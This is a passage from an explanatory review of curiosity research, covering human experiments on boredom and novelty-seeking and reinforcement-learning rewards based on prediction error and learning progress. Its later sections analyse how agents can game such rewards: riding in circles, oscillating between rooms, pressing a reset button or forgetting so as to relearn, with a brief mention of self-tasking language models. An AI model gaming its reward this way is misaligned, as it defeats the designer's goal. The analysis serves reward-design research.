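*Challenges of the disengaged mind* (Wilson, 2014) describes 11 studies of a much milder kind of emptiness. In most of them, students put away their phones and other belongings and sat in a bare room for 6 to 15 minutes, where they were asked to entertain themselves by thinking. As in Sun and Firestone's Homeostatic Room, the students were comfortable and lacked only something to do.

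In the first six studies, 146 students rated their enjoyment of the experience at an average of 5.12 on a nine-point scale. Another study compared two groups of 15 people at home. Those who could read, listen to music or browse the web rated their enjoyment at an average of 6.87, and those who could only think rated it at 3.20.

In the best-known study, Wilson's team gave participants a mild electric shock and asked whether they would pay to avoid another. Each participant then spent 15 minutes alone with a button that delivered the same shock. Among the 42 who had said they would pay, 12 of 18 men and 6 of 24 women pressed it at least once. One man pressed it 190 times. The team concluded that being alone with their thoughts was unpleasant enough to drive many people to shock themselves.

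In *Is thinking really aversive?*, Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014) interpret the same data differently. They point out that 24 of the 42 participants never pressed the button, and that the midpoint of the enjoyment scale meant "somewhat enjoyable". The participants had also rated the shock as only slightly unpleasant. When the experimenters asked the 18 who had pressed it why they had, 14 mentioned curiosity about the shock or its effects, and only four mentioned boredom.

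In their reply, *Would you fund this movie?*, Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) object that these people already knew what the shock felt like. They also doubt that people can reliably report why they did something. But they quote one participant who wanted to know whether the shock would hurt as much the second time. One shock doesn't answer that question, so people could still have been curious after it.

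Eder, Maas and colleagues tested the two explanations in four experiments with 254 people (*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, 2022). They adjusted the shock for each person until that person found it slightly painful. If people press the button to escape from thinking, they should choose the least painful distraction available.

- **Four kinds of shock.** Participants could choose a familiar, weaker, stronger or random shock. Of 70 people, 62 shocked themselves, and most tried every kind.
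- **A sample of each beforehand.** When participants had felt all four kinds before the waiting period, 47 of 59 still shocked themselves.
- **A harmless button.** When one of the buttons did nothing, 88% of participants still shocked themselves. They pressed the mild-shock button more than the strong one, with medians of 13.5 and 5.5 presses.
- **Help with thinking.** When the screen displayed pleasant topics that participants had listed earlier, about as many shocked themselves as when it displayed unpleasant topics or none.

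Eder and colleagues conclude that curiosity is a better explanation for the shocks than escape from boredom. In the two experiments that recorded timing, people pressed most in the first few minutes and then less and less. Boredom usually grows during a wait, so it should have made them press more over time.

Their evidence that sampling the shocks beforehand satisfied some of the curiosity is weaker than it looks. It rests on a drop from 89% to 80% in the share of people who shocked themselves. Their test result (z = 1.95) matches a calculation that treats the 89% as exact, although it comes from only 70 people. An ordinary comparison of the two groups gives a z of about 1.4, so the drop could easily be chance. The median number of shocks per person also rose, from 10 to 22.

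People in a nearly empty room therefore look for something to happen, and many will accept some pain to get it. Friston can say that they did not expect the room to be so empty. But their behaviour looks more like exploration, because they did not need to try every kind of shock just to end an unexpected lack of stimulation. A later section covers why people seek out unpleasant experiences such as fear.

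### A noisy TV for people

Researchers have often assumed that people, unlike curiosity-driven machines, soon lose interest in noise. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025), using a maze of 61 images. Each image appeared above three grey disks, and clicking a disk led to another image or back to the same one.

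The maze had four parts:

- **The path.** Six images led to the goals. On each one, a particular disk took the participant one step forward.
- **The traps.** A wrong disk on the path led to one of two trap images, from which the way out went back to the start.
- **The random region.** On the fourth image of the path, one disk led to one of 50 further images, chosen at random. From there, two disks led to another random image, and the third always led back to the path.
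- **The goals.** Three goal images were worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Participants had to reach any goal five times, and they knew all three existed.

Nothing in the random region led to a goal. The path led to the same goal every time, because the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in 100 million. The researchers secretly varied the value of that goal. A participant who kept returning to a 2-franc goal would earn a total of 10 francs, but could hope for 18 by finding the 4-franc goal after the first round. A participant who had already found the 4-franc goal had nothing to gain by searching further.

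The researchers recruited 63 people and analysed data from 57, of whom 21 had the 2-franc goal, 19 the 3-franc goal and 17 the 4-franc goal. Once they had found the goal, they could return to it in five or six clicks, but many went back to the random region instead. People with less valuable goals searched longer and spent a larger share of their time among the random images. Both measures had a correlation of about −0.5 with the goal's value.

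The 2-franc group searched for about as long in the fifth round as in the second. The data favour a constant search length over a changing one by 3.7 to 1, which is modest evidence. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept exploring the random region, though they had already found the best reward.

Poor memory for the maze doesn't explain this. When participants drew maps of it afterwards, each link on the path appeared on at least 75% of the maps, and 30 of the 57 participants drew the whole path correctly.

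### Why novelty fitted best

Modirshanechi and colleagues compared three intrinsic rewards, which have different effects in the random region.

**Surprise** is the surprisal of the next image, given the last image and the disk. A jump into the region yields ln 50 ≈ 3.9 nats every time, even for an agent that knows the odds, while a click whose result is certain yields 0.

**Information gain** here concerns where each disk leads, so it fades once the agent has learned that the jumps are random.

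**Novelty** is the negative logarithm of an image's share of all images seen so far, regardless of where the agent came from. Suppose half of the images a participant has seen were in the random region. Its 50 images then average 1% each, which gives a novelty of 4.6 nats. The eight images on the path and in the traps average 6.25% each, which gives 2.8 nats. The random images remain more novel because there are so many of them. The difference would disappear only if all 58 images were equally familiar, which would require spending 50/58 of the time (86%) in the random region.

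The 2-franc group's steady searching is evidence against information gain, but either surprise or novelty could explain it. To tell these two apart, the researchers simulated participants with four models. Three models weighed money against one intrinsic reward each (surprise, novelty or information gain), and the fourth had no intrinsic reward. The researchers fitted each model to two-thirds of the participants and tested how well it predicted the choices of the rest.

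Novelty best explained the behaviour of most participants, and information gain came second. The ranking was the same in each of the three groups. The novelty model predicted more than 40% of individual clicks in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. It also came closest to reproducing 43 statistics of the participants' behaviour, such as the share of time they spent in the random region. This agrees with the smaller experiment by Xu and colleagues, whose maze had no random region.

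A 2023 conference poster on the 2-franc group, *Novelty drives human exploration even when it is suboptimal*, stated that the behaviour was not consistent with surprise or information gain. In the more cautious 2025 paper, Modirshanechi and colleagues call novelty a strong candidate but note that the other two models also roughly reproduced several of the patterns. The models with an intrinsic reward had 27 adjustable parameters each, and the researchers describe them as tools for summarising thousands of clicks. They say they can't be confident that the novelty model reflects what people's minds do. They did not preregister the study, so readers can't check which analyses they had planned before seeing the data.

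The researchers excluded six participants. Two had not finished, and the other four had taken more than three times their group's average number of clicks after the first round. The researchers attributed this to inattention, but those four could equally have been stuck at the noisy TV, which the experiment set out to measure. Three of them had the 4-franc goal, so the published results may understate how much people explore when they have nothing to gain.

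Much of the other groups' searching was reasonable. They knew that better goals existed, and the random region contained most of the images. Someone clicking at random inside it would need about 220 clicks, on average, to see all 50 of its images. As far as they knew, an unseen image might have been a goal, and clicking took only time. The 4-franc group provides the clearest evidence of attraction to noise for its own sake, but it had only 17 people and not all of them explored.

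Modirshanechi and colleagues also stress that their participants acted rather than passively watching a flickering screen. Each click brought a new picture, as when someone changes television channels. Curiosity-driven machines, too, had more trouble with noise they could trigger. The researchers compare the participants' behaviour to endless scrolling on social media.

### Do people notice when they are learning?

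In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) had 382 people play an online guessing game with four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, a participant saw a monster from one family, guessed which of two foods it liked and learned whether the guess was right. The monster's appearance determined its preference in three of the families, by rules of increasing difficulty, and the preference was random in the fourth. After 15 compulsory turns with each family, participants chose which family to see on each of 250 further turns.

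The researchers told 196 participants to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test. The other 186 received no goal. The table gives the share of turns each group spent on each family.

| What decided the monster's preference | Told to learn (%) | No goal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6 | 33.0 |
| One feature, with an irrelevant one added | 19.3 | 21.4 |
| Two features combined | 23.2 | 22.2 |
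| Nothing (random) | 36.9 | 23.4 |

People who were trying to learn used about 92 of their 250 turns on the one family they could learn nothing from. People without a goal chose it about as often as if they had picked families at random.

Ten and colleagues then modelled each person's choices with the formula

value of a family = a × (recent share of correct guesses) + b × (recent change in that share),

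where the second term is learning progress. For more than 70% of participants, this predicted choices better than either term alone, after a penalty for the extra parameter. Among people whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families. Among those who mainly sought out families they often got wrong, 35% did.

This is good evidence that people notice their own progress, but weaker evidence that they generally pursue it. The average weight on progress was close to zero in both groups (0.08 and 0.06 after normalisation), with a standard deviation of about 0.63. Many participants must therefore have had a negative weight, meaning they tended to leave a family when they were improving at it. The link with mastery could also run the other way, since people who are good at the hardest rule make progress on it and so appear to be following progress.

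In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022), people moved freely between environments that contained learnable but noisy sequences. They were more likely to stay where they were learning faster. The learning progress they expected and the novelty of the environment both influenced where they went next.

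### Noise that attracts the eye and uncertainty that repels

Some attraction to unpredictable things seems to be involuntary. Pearson, Chong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Modulated Attentional Capture*, paid people to move their eyes to a diamond among circles as fast as possible. One circle was coloured, and its colour indicated how many points were available. One colour meant 0 or 100 points with equal probability, and another meant 40 or 60. Looking at the coloured circle only slowed people down, but they looked at it more often when it was the 0-or-100 colour. In another experiment, people looked more often at the more variable colour even though it was worth less on average.

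This result separates squared error from surprisal, two measures of error that usually rise together. Each colour had two equally likely outcomes, so each outcome had a surprisal of 1 bit. The forecast that minimises squared error is 50 points for both colours, which gives a squared error of 2,500 for the variable colour and 100 for the steadier one. Participants' gaze therefore tracked the size of the error, not the surprisal. Pearson and colleagues suggest that attention favours things with uncertain consequences because learning about them might reduce uncertainty later. Here the outcomes were random, so once people knew the odds, looking could not reduce their uncertainty any further.

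*Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* reports that people approached uncertainty up to a point but avoided it when their overall uncertainty was highest. The proposed reason is that mental capacity is limited, so someone who is already uncertain about many things may do better to start with something more manageable. None of the three intrinsic rewards in the maze study would produce this pattern by itself, because each always favours more of the quantity it measures.

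### Why the results differ

The maze and the monsters were noisy in different ways. The maze's random region kept showing participants pictures they had rarely or never seen. The random monsters varied in only two features, so people probably soon knew what they all looked like, and only the food remained unpredictable. Someone who seeks novelty would therefore be drawn to the random region but have no special reason to choose the random monsters.

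Participants also received different feedback in the two tasks. After every guess about a monster, they learned whether they were right, so they could tell whether they were improving. In the maze, they learned nothing about their progress until they reached a goal. Learning progress is hard to track without some measure of performance, whereas novelty requires only a memory of what has appeared before. In their 2023 poster, Modirshanechi and colleagues suggest that people explore complex environments with strategies that require little computation but are not optimal, such as seeking novelty.

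In both experiments, people spent more time on noise when they expected to find something. In the maze, they explored the random region more when they had reason to hope for a better reward. With the monsters, they spent more time on the random family when the researchers had told them to learn about all four families. Believing there was something left to find gave them a reason to persist, and the noise gave them no clear sign that they should stop.

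*Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity* offers a more general explanation, in which curiosity serves to make a person's knowledge more useful. The structure of the environment then determines whether it is best to investigate highly or moderately uncertain things. The paper's experiments support this prediction. This explanation would account for why people seem to follow different rules in different tasks, but not for which signal the brain computes to do so.

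A maze with two regions of 50 images each, one showing its images in random order and the other in a fixed order, would test the competing explanations more directly. People who seek only novelty should like both regions equally, those who seek surprise should prefer the random one, and those who seek information gain should eventually lose interest in both.

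## Does rewarding learning progress avoid both traps?

An agent rewarded for learning progress gets no reward in a dark room, where its predictions are already perfect, or at a noisy TV, where they never improve. In the three-room example, its predictions improve only in the puzzle room. The gain is 0.1 on the first visit and about 0.014 on the twentieth. The gains add up to 1, and after that the agent has no more reason to be in the puzzle room than in the other two.

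Rewarding true learning progress therefore avoids both traps. But an agent observes only its errors and must estimate its progress from them, and estimating it carelessly makes the TV attractive again.

### Progress as compression

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) proposes rewarding an agent for each bit it saves by finding a shorter way to encode its past observations. For example, if an agent has stored 100 binary digits as 100 bits and then finds a way to encode them in 60, it receives a reward of 40.

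- If they are all zeros and the agent already knows this, its encoding is as short as it can be, so it earns nothing.
- If they are random, they take about 100 bits however long the agent studies them, so it again earns nothing.
- If they alternate between 0 and 1 and the agent hasn't noticed, it first needs 100 bits. Once it finds the rule, it might need only 10, which earns it a single reward of 90.

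Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to an observer who can compress them well, and interesting while the observer is still getting better at compressing them. He describes science in the same way. Newton's law of gravity takes few symbols to write, but it shortens the description of every falling apple.

The agent can also learn where to expect progress. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, Schmidhuber imagines a world of red and blue boxes. Each red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box contains white noise. An agent rewarded for progress only has to learn to open the next unopened red box, even though it has never seen what is inside.

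### Measuring progress region by region

The simplest way to estimate progress is to compare the agent's recent errors with its earlier ones, whatever it was doing. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, explain why this fails for a robot with several activities. An agent that walks from the TV room to the dark room sees its error drop from about 1 to 0, even though it has learned nothing. A robot that measures progress this way is drawn to switching between activities instead of practising any of them.

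Their solution is to compare errors only within the same kind of situation:

1. The robot stores every experience, meaning what it sensed, what it did and what happened next. All experiences start in one region.
2. When a region contains too many experiences, the program splits it in two, choosing the split that makes the outcomes within each part as similar as possible.
3. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors.
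4. The robot averages roughly the last 25 errors in a region and compares the result with the same average 15 predictions earlier. The drop is its learning progress there.
5. The robot usually chooses the action that belongs to the region with the most recent progress, and sometimes acts at random.

Oudeyer and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that shared a room with a toy and tried to predict its distance from the toy. The robot could set the speed of its two wheels and the pitch of a sound. One band of pitches made the toy move at random, a second made it jump to the robot, and a third made it stand still, so the distance depended on how the robot moved. The robot had no built-in information that pitch mattered, but its first split separated the random band from the others almost exactly.

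After about 250 steps, the robot concentrated on making the toy jump to it, which was the easiest result to predict. It then moved on to the stationary toy, and it rarely made the sounds that led to random movement. Over 100 runs, it learned to predict its distance from the stationary toy about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random. In a typical run, the random robot was ahead for the first 3,000 actions, because the other robot was still concentrating on making the toy jump to it.

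### How chance brings back the TV

The robot's reward was negative when its errors rose. Suppose a designer thinks an agent shouldn't be punished for a bad run, and so rewards only improvements. After every 25 visits to a room, the agent compares its mean squared error over those visits with its mean over the previous 25.

In the TV room, the squared error of a single visit has a variance of 2. The mean over 25 visits has a variance of 0.08, and the difference between two such means has a standard deviation of 0.4. Half of these differences are improvements by chance, so the expected reward stays at 0.4/√(2π) ≈ 0.16 for every comparison. The puzzle room gives 0.34 at the first comparison but 0.02 at the next, so the agent ends up at the TV.

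Changing the length of the window doesn't solve the problem:

| Visits per window | Puzzle, first comparison | Puzzle, second comparison | TV, every comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| 400 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Longer windows reduce the TV's reward, but they also average out the puzzle's progress. With 400 visits per window, the TV gives more reward than the puzzle from the first comparison.

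A signed reward, which counts rises in error as losses, works better. The TV's reward then averages 0, because chance falls and rises in error cancel out. But an agent that goes wherever the latest comparison looks best can still choose wrongly. With 25 visits per window, the TV looks better than the puzzle about 19% of the time at the first comparison and almost half the time at the second.

Schmidhuber avoids chance improvements by testing the old model and the new one on the same data. In the TV room both models predict 0, so they make the same errors on any set of draws and the measured progress is exactly 0. The full test uses the agent's entire history and takes longer as that history grows, so practical systems test on only part of it.

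Testing on the same data creates a different risk, because the new model has already seen those data. If it memorised every number the TV had shown, its error on them would fall from 1 to 0, but it would predict the next number no better than before. Schmidhuber addresses this by counting the length of the model as well as the length of the encoded data. Storing random numbers lengthens the model by about as many bits as it removes from the encoded data, so memorising them earns no reward.

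### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues designed a method called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM) for agents that see images, where dividing experience into regions is difficult. It uses two neural networks. The first predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. The second predicts how large an error the first network would have made before its latest update. The reward is

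expected log error before the update − actual log error after it,

where the log error is the logarithm of the mean squared error. At a TV, the second network learns the usual size of the error, so the reward averages 0.

Each visit to the puzzle room removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the log error falls by −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 every time. The reward is therefore the same on the thousandth visit as on the first, even though the error is negligible by then. In practice, noise in the observations or a limit on the network's accuracy would stop the error from falling, and the reward would fade.

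The first test used images of handwritten digits. One starting image was always followed by the same picture, and another was followed by a random one. LPM's rewards for both fell to about zero within 150 training steps, while subtracting predicted noise took about 400. EDT, which rewards observations far from those in the agent's memory, kept giving higher rewards for the random pictures.

The 3D maze had 2,176 places to visit. LPM reached the most places with both kinds of noise, 1,434 with the wall of random pixels and 1,340 with the noise that the agent could trigger. Without noise, EDT came first with 1,276. Hou and colleagues give LPM's average over all three versions as 1,347.6, which implies about 1,269 without noise. Resisting distraction can't explain why LPM did better with noise than without it, so part of its lead may come from chance or from details of the maze.

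In MountainCar, LPM visited 76.5% of the possible combinations of position and speed without noise and 67.0% with it, the smallest drop of any method. But four other methods did better without noise, including disagreement and Pathak's features, which both covered about 91%. With noise, LPM covered only six percentage points more than disagreement. Each method had just five runs, and LPM's results varied widely from run to run, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

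The Atari results are stronger evidence that LPM resists noise. The researchers used three games, each with and without noise that the agent could trigger, and LPM scored highest in four of the six cases. Noise lowered its score by less than 5% in two games and made almost no difference in the third. The best method in the noise-free version of *Space Invaders* scored nothing in the version with noise. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed about 50 million.

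### Does the theorem show that the reward tracks information gain?

In their abstract, Hou and colleagues call LPM's reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain. This should mean that whenever one experience provides more information than another, it also earns more reward. Their theorem proves two other things, under simplifying assumptions:

- The reward is at least (information gain)/c, where c is a positive constant.
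- The reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

A lower bound and a shared zero point don't make the relationship monotone. The two cases below satisfy the theorem's assumptions with c = 1. In each, the agent starts by assigning equal probability to several models, and the data then favour one of them.

| Models at the start | What the data show | Information gain (nats) | Reward |
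|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One has a squared error a million times smaller than the other | 0.69 | 6.91 |
| 4 | One has a squared error 100 times smaller than the other three | 1.22 | 3.45 |

The second experience provides more information but produces half as much reward as the first. With two equally likely models, the information gain cannot exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.69, while the reward keeps growing as the gap between the models' errors widens.

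The theorem's result is still useful for avoiding the traps, because an experience that teaches the agent nothing gets no reward. But the theorem describes an idealised reward that is averaged over everything the agent believed beforehand and is never negative. The networks only approximate this reward, and their reward for a single observation can be negative.

Hou and colleagues also considered saving a copy of the old prediction network and testing the old and new versions on the same observation, much as Schmidhuber recommends. They argue against this because the reward could be negative even when the agent had gained information. But their proof requires the old model to fit the data better than the new one, which is impossible if the new model is the best-fitting one, as they recommend. A different problem is that the agent would earn no reward if the saved copy happened to fit the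 data perfectly already, whatever the agent as a whole had learned.

At the TV, using the saved copy would give steadier rewards than LPM. Once both versions predict 0, their errors on each draw are identical, so the reward is exactly 0. LPM compares the error on each draw with an average, so its rewards for single draws would have a standard deviation of about 2.2. The scatter is much smaller for images made of independent random pixels, because each error is already an average over many pixels.

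### When the loss stands still

All these methods infer progress from errors. Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, object that a model's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) can stay flat while the model is learning. Neural networks sometimes show no improvement for a long time and then improve abruptly. Their loss can also rise for a while before it falls. A reward based on falling loss would be zero during the plateau and negative during the rise, even if the network was forming the internal structure that later made it accurate.

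Blad and colleagues therefore measure changes in the network itself. For every training example, the learning algorithm computes a gradient, which indicates how each of the network's weights should change to reduce the error on that example. Momentum is a running average of recent gradients. Examples with a learnable pattern tend to push a weight in the same direction, so their effects accumulate. Random examples push it in different directions, so their effects mostly cancel. An example's score is, roughly, the sum over all weights of

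|gradient × momentum| / typical squared gradient.

Suppose every example pushes one weight up or down by 1. If every push is upward, the momentum and the score both approach 1. If the directions are random, the momentum stays close to 0, and the average score is about 0.02 with the paper's settings. The averaging happens before the formula discards the sign, so chance improvements don't accumulate as they did with the windows. One of Schmidhuber's 1991 designs worked similarly. A second network learned to predict how each update would change the first network's output, and the reward was the absolute value of that prediction.

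However, momentum is a property of the weights, not of individual examples. If half the examples come from a puzzle that always pushes a weight upwards and half come from a TV that pushes it at random, the momentum is about 0.5, and puzzle and TV examples both score about 0.5. The agent can therefore be rewarded for watching noise while it is learning something else with the same weights.

This may help explain the results of the first experiment. Blad and colleagues trained an image classifier that could choose between four groups of pictures. The labels in one group were reliable, and those in the others were partly random, with 50%, 67% or 75% noise. A reward for prediction error led the classifier to spend far too much time on the noisiest group. The new reward led it to divide its time almost equally among the groups, so it neither strongly favored the noisy ones nor avoided them. Once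 it had learned the reliable group, it chose that group slightly less often than the others. It learned about as well as it would have by choosing groups at random.

The method was more clearly useful in a navigation task, where an agent had to pass through a chain of rooms to reach a goal. The agent saw only what was in front of it, so whenever it turned, it saw things it couldn't have predicted. This made turning an unintended noisy TV. With six rooms, an agent using Pathak's features and prediction error spent most of its steps turning and did hardly better than one with no curiosity. An agent with the same features solved the task when the researchers replaced the prediction error with their score. They ran each version 50 times.

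None of these experiments tests the original objection. Blad and colleagues acknowledge that in the classifier experiments, their score ranked the groups in the same order as a simple measure of changing loss. To show that measuring the network is better than measuring the loss, they would need a task in which the loss stays flat during useful learning. They also haven't compared their method with LPM in the navigation task.

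### Delayed progress

Progress can also come long after the actions that make it possible. A child may have to practise scales for weeks before they can learn a piece of music. Oudeyer and colleagues deliberately avoided this difficulty by having their robot consider only the progress it expected from its next action. An agent that plans further ahead still discounts future progress, and with a discount factor γ of 0.95, progress 50 steps away counts for only 8% of its value. Schmidhuber recommends not discounting at all where possible, but he notes that long delays make it hard to work out which earlier actions led to the progress.

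A harder problem is that the agent may be unable to predict whether it will make progress. An unsolved puzzle and a noisy TV can produce the same record of errors, with no decline. An agent that gives up after 50 visits without progress will stop watching the TV, but it will also abandon anything that takes more than 50 visits to begin to learn.

Whether something is learnable also depends on the learner. Schmidhuber gives the example of the digits of π, which a short program can compute exactly but which look random to a simple statistical learner. Such a learner would move on from the digits, as it should, because it could never get better at predicting them.

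### Learnable trivia

A reward for progress doesn't depend on whether the thing learned is worth knowing. Blad and colleagues showed this in another version of their classifier experiment, where they gave each picture an arbitrary but permanent label, so a particular picture of a cat might always be labelled "dog". The classifier could learn these labels only by memorising them, and their method rewarded it for doing so. They acknowledge that the method can't distinguish useful learning from memorisation and regard this as a limit of learning progress itself.

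Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help an agent predict the future and solve outside tasks, and he says this ignores the possibility that curiosity is harmful. But even harmless learning can take time away from those tasks. Suppose the puzzle room contains an endless supply of different puzzles, like the red boxes. The first visit to each puzzle gives the most progress, 0.1, so an agent rewarded for the drop in squared error does best to start a new puzzle every time and never finish one. With a discount factor of 0.95, doing this forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2. If reaching an outside goal ends the episode and gives a single reward of 1, the agent will never go to the goal, even if it is one step away.

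## Would an agent that values error reduction create errors to reduce?

The agent in the last example had an endless supply of puzzles. An agent without that supply might create its own puzzles by disrupting something it can already predict and then learning to predict it again. Whether this increases its total reward depends on how the reward function treats the initial rise in error.

### When rises in error count as losses

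Suppose the reward at each step is the fall in the error the agent experiences, so a rise of 0.3 earns −0.3. This agent compares each error with the one before, even if it has changed rooms in between. Call the starting error e₀ and the later ones e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on. With a discount factor γ, the total reward is

(e₀ − e₁) + γ(e₁ − e₂) + γ²(e₂ − e₃) + …

Each later error appears twice. For example, e₁ is subtracted once in full and then added back at γ times its value, so it contributes −(1 − γ)e₁. Collecting the terms in the same way for every error gives

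total reward = e₀ − (1 − γ)(e₁ + γe₂ + γ²e₃ + …).

The agent can't change e₀, so it maximises its reward by minimising the discounted sum of its later errors. It therefore goes back to the dark room. Suppose γ is 0.95 and the agent has just seen an error of 1 on its first visit to the puzzle room. Moving to the dark room for good is worth 1, while staying to solve the puzzle is worth 0.69, because the same fall in error takes longer.

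An agent that creates an error and then removes it loses a small amount of reward. With a discount factor of 0.95, raising its error by 1 and lowering it again at the next step earns −1 + 0.95 = −0.05. Without discounting, the rise and fall cancel exactly, and the total reward over any period is the first error minus the last. The agent will still accept a temporary rise if that prevents larger errors later, but it has no reason to create errors just to remove them.

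Some psychological theories of curiosity have a similar gap. In their review, Oudeyer and colleagues describe Leon Festinger's 1957 theory that people try to reduce conflicts between what they think and what they perceive, and Jerome Kagan's later proposal that people try to reduce uncertainty. The reviewers object that neither theory explains spontaneous exploration that *increases* uncertainty.

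### When only falls count

If the designer rewards falls in error but ignores rises, the agent can go back and forth between the TV, where the average error is 1, and the dark room, where it is 0. Each round trip takes two steps and earns 1, so the agent can earn an average of 0.5 per step forever without learning anything. The table compares both rules, with the same starting point and discount factor as before.

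| Plan | Total if rises count as losses | Total if rises are ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the dark room | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stay in the puzzle room | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Alternate between dark room and TV | 0.51 | 10.26 |
| Stay at the TV | 0 | 0 |

These figures use the average error at the TV. If the agent compared individual errors instead, random drops in error would earn it about 0.64 per step at the TV, and it would do better to stay there than to alternate.

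As the previous section explained, Oudeyer and colleagues warn that a robot would keep switching between activities if it compared its errors across them. But the reward they describe is negative when error rises, so switching back to the less predictable activity should cancel the reward gained by switching away from it. By the algebra above, a robot that predicted these negative rewards correctly would switch once, to its most predictable activity, and stay there. It would alternate endlessly only if the reward ignored rises in error or the robot failed to anticipate them.

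A designer might also penalize rises in error at a lower rate than falls are rewarded. If a rise of 1 carries a penalty of w and the agent removes the error at the next step, the cycle yields a net reward of γ − w. With γ at 0.95, even a penalty of 0.9 leaves a net reward of 0.05 per cycle. If the error falls only after 20 steps, the reward for the repair is discounted to 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 at the time of the damage, so a penalty of 0.4 is enough to make the net reward negative.

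### The bicycle that rode in circles

A well-known agent exploited a reward of this kind, though for reducing distance rather than error. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

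If the goal is far away, a bicycle riding in a circle moves towards it for half of each lap and away from it for the other half. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle therefore earns credit for about 60 metres of approach per lap without getting any nearer overall.

Klassen (2016), in slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes this result and gives a simpler example. An agent moves along a row of positions that leads to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forwards and a step back then total (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1, so without discounting the agent can get more reward by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, the two steps total −2, as they did originally.

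Klassen's slides present a paper of the same name by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, which turns this correction into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole sequence of moves, each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so they cancel and leave −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every plan gains or loses this same amount, so the plan that was best before the designer added the reward is still best.

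Ng and colleagues also prove that any extra reward without this form can make the agent prefer a worse plan in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment in advance. They trace some well-known bugs in reward design to rewards that lack this form.

If the potential is minus the prediction error, the rule gives an extra reward of (old error − γ × new error) for each step. The reward in the derivation above was (old error − new error), which is lower by (1 − γ) × new error. The agent returns to the dark room only because of this small difference. If the designer multiplies the new error by γ, every plan earns exactly e₀, so the reward no longer favours returning to the dark room or any other plan.

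Many learning algorithms keep Q-values, which are estimates of how much reward each action will eventually bring. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that an agent that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as one that starts with different Q-values and receives no extra reward. Potential-based rewards therefore give the agent a head start but no lasting motive.

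This is an advantage for an engineer who wants the agent to finish an outside task. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes ways to convert any intrinsic reward into an extended version of this form, so that an agent that has converged on an optimal policy can't exploit it. The usual alternative is to shrink the intrinsic reward until the bad behaviour stops, but that may make the reward less useful and doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The same property is a drawback in a theory of why animals explore, because a reward that never changes which plan is best can't explain a preference for exploring.

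### Comparing only similar situations

If the agent compares errors only within the same kind of situation, as Oudeyer and colleagues' robot did, it gets no reward for moving from the TV to the dark room and no penalty for moving from the dark room to an unsolved puzzle, so it has a reason to leave the dark room. If increases in error within a room count as negative reward, the most total reward the agent can get from that room, without discounting, is the room's initial error minus the lowest error the agent can reach there.

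This limits the reward from each situation but not the number of situations. Suppose the puzzle room has a button that replaces the pattern with a new one in a single step. If the program treats the new pattern as part of the same situation, the error rises when the agent presses the button, and the loss cancels the earlier gain. If it treats the new pattern as a new situation, the agent keeps what it earned from the old pattern and can earn more by learning the new one.

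The best plan is then to press the button after every four visits, which earns about 0.069 per step indefinitely. The agent abandons each puzzle with two-thirds of the error remaining, because the early visits bring the fastest progress. It never finishes learning anything, though its behaviour might look like curiosity. Language models that set their own tasks have something like this button, and a later section discusses them.

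Oudeyer and colleagues' robot was less open to this exploit. When its program divided a region of experience in two, both new regions started with the old region's list of errors, so the division did not erase the record. A division could still produce a false gain, but only once. If a region had mixed the TV and the dark room in equal parts, its average error would be 0.5. After the division, the average error in the dark room's region would start at 0.5 and soon fall to 0, although the robot had learned nothing. The robot also looked only one step ahead, so it would not have accepted a loss now to gain more later.

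### Forgetting and relearning

An agent could also create errors by forgetting. Imagine two puzzles that share a memory, so that ten visits to one remove 65% of its error but erase everything the agent has learned about the other. If the program compares a puzzle's error just before and just after each visit, it never measures what the agent forgets while visiting the other puzzle. The agent can then alternate between the puzzles in blocks of ten and earn an average of 0.065 per visit forever.

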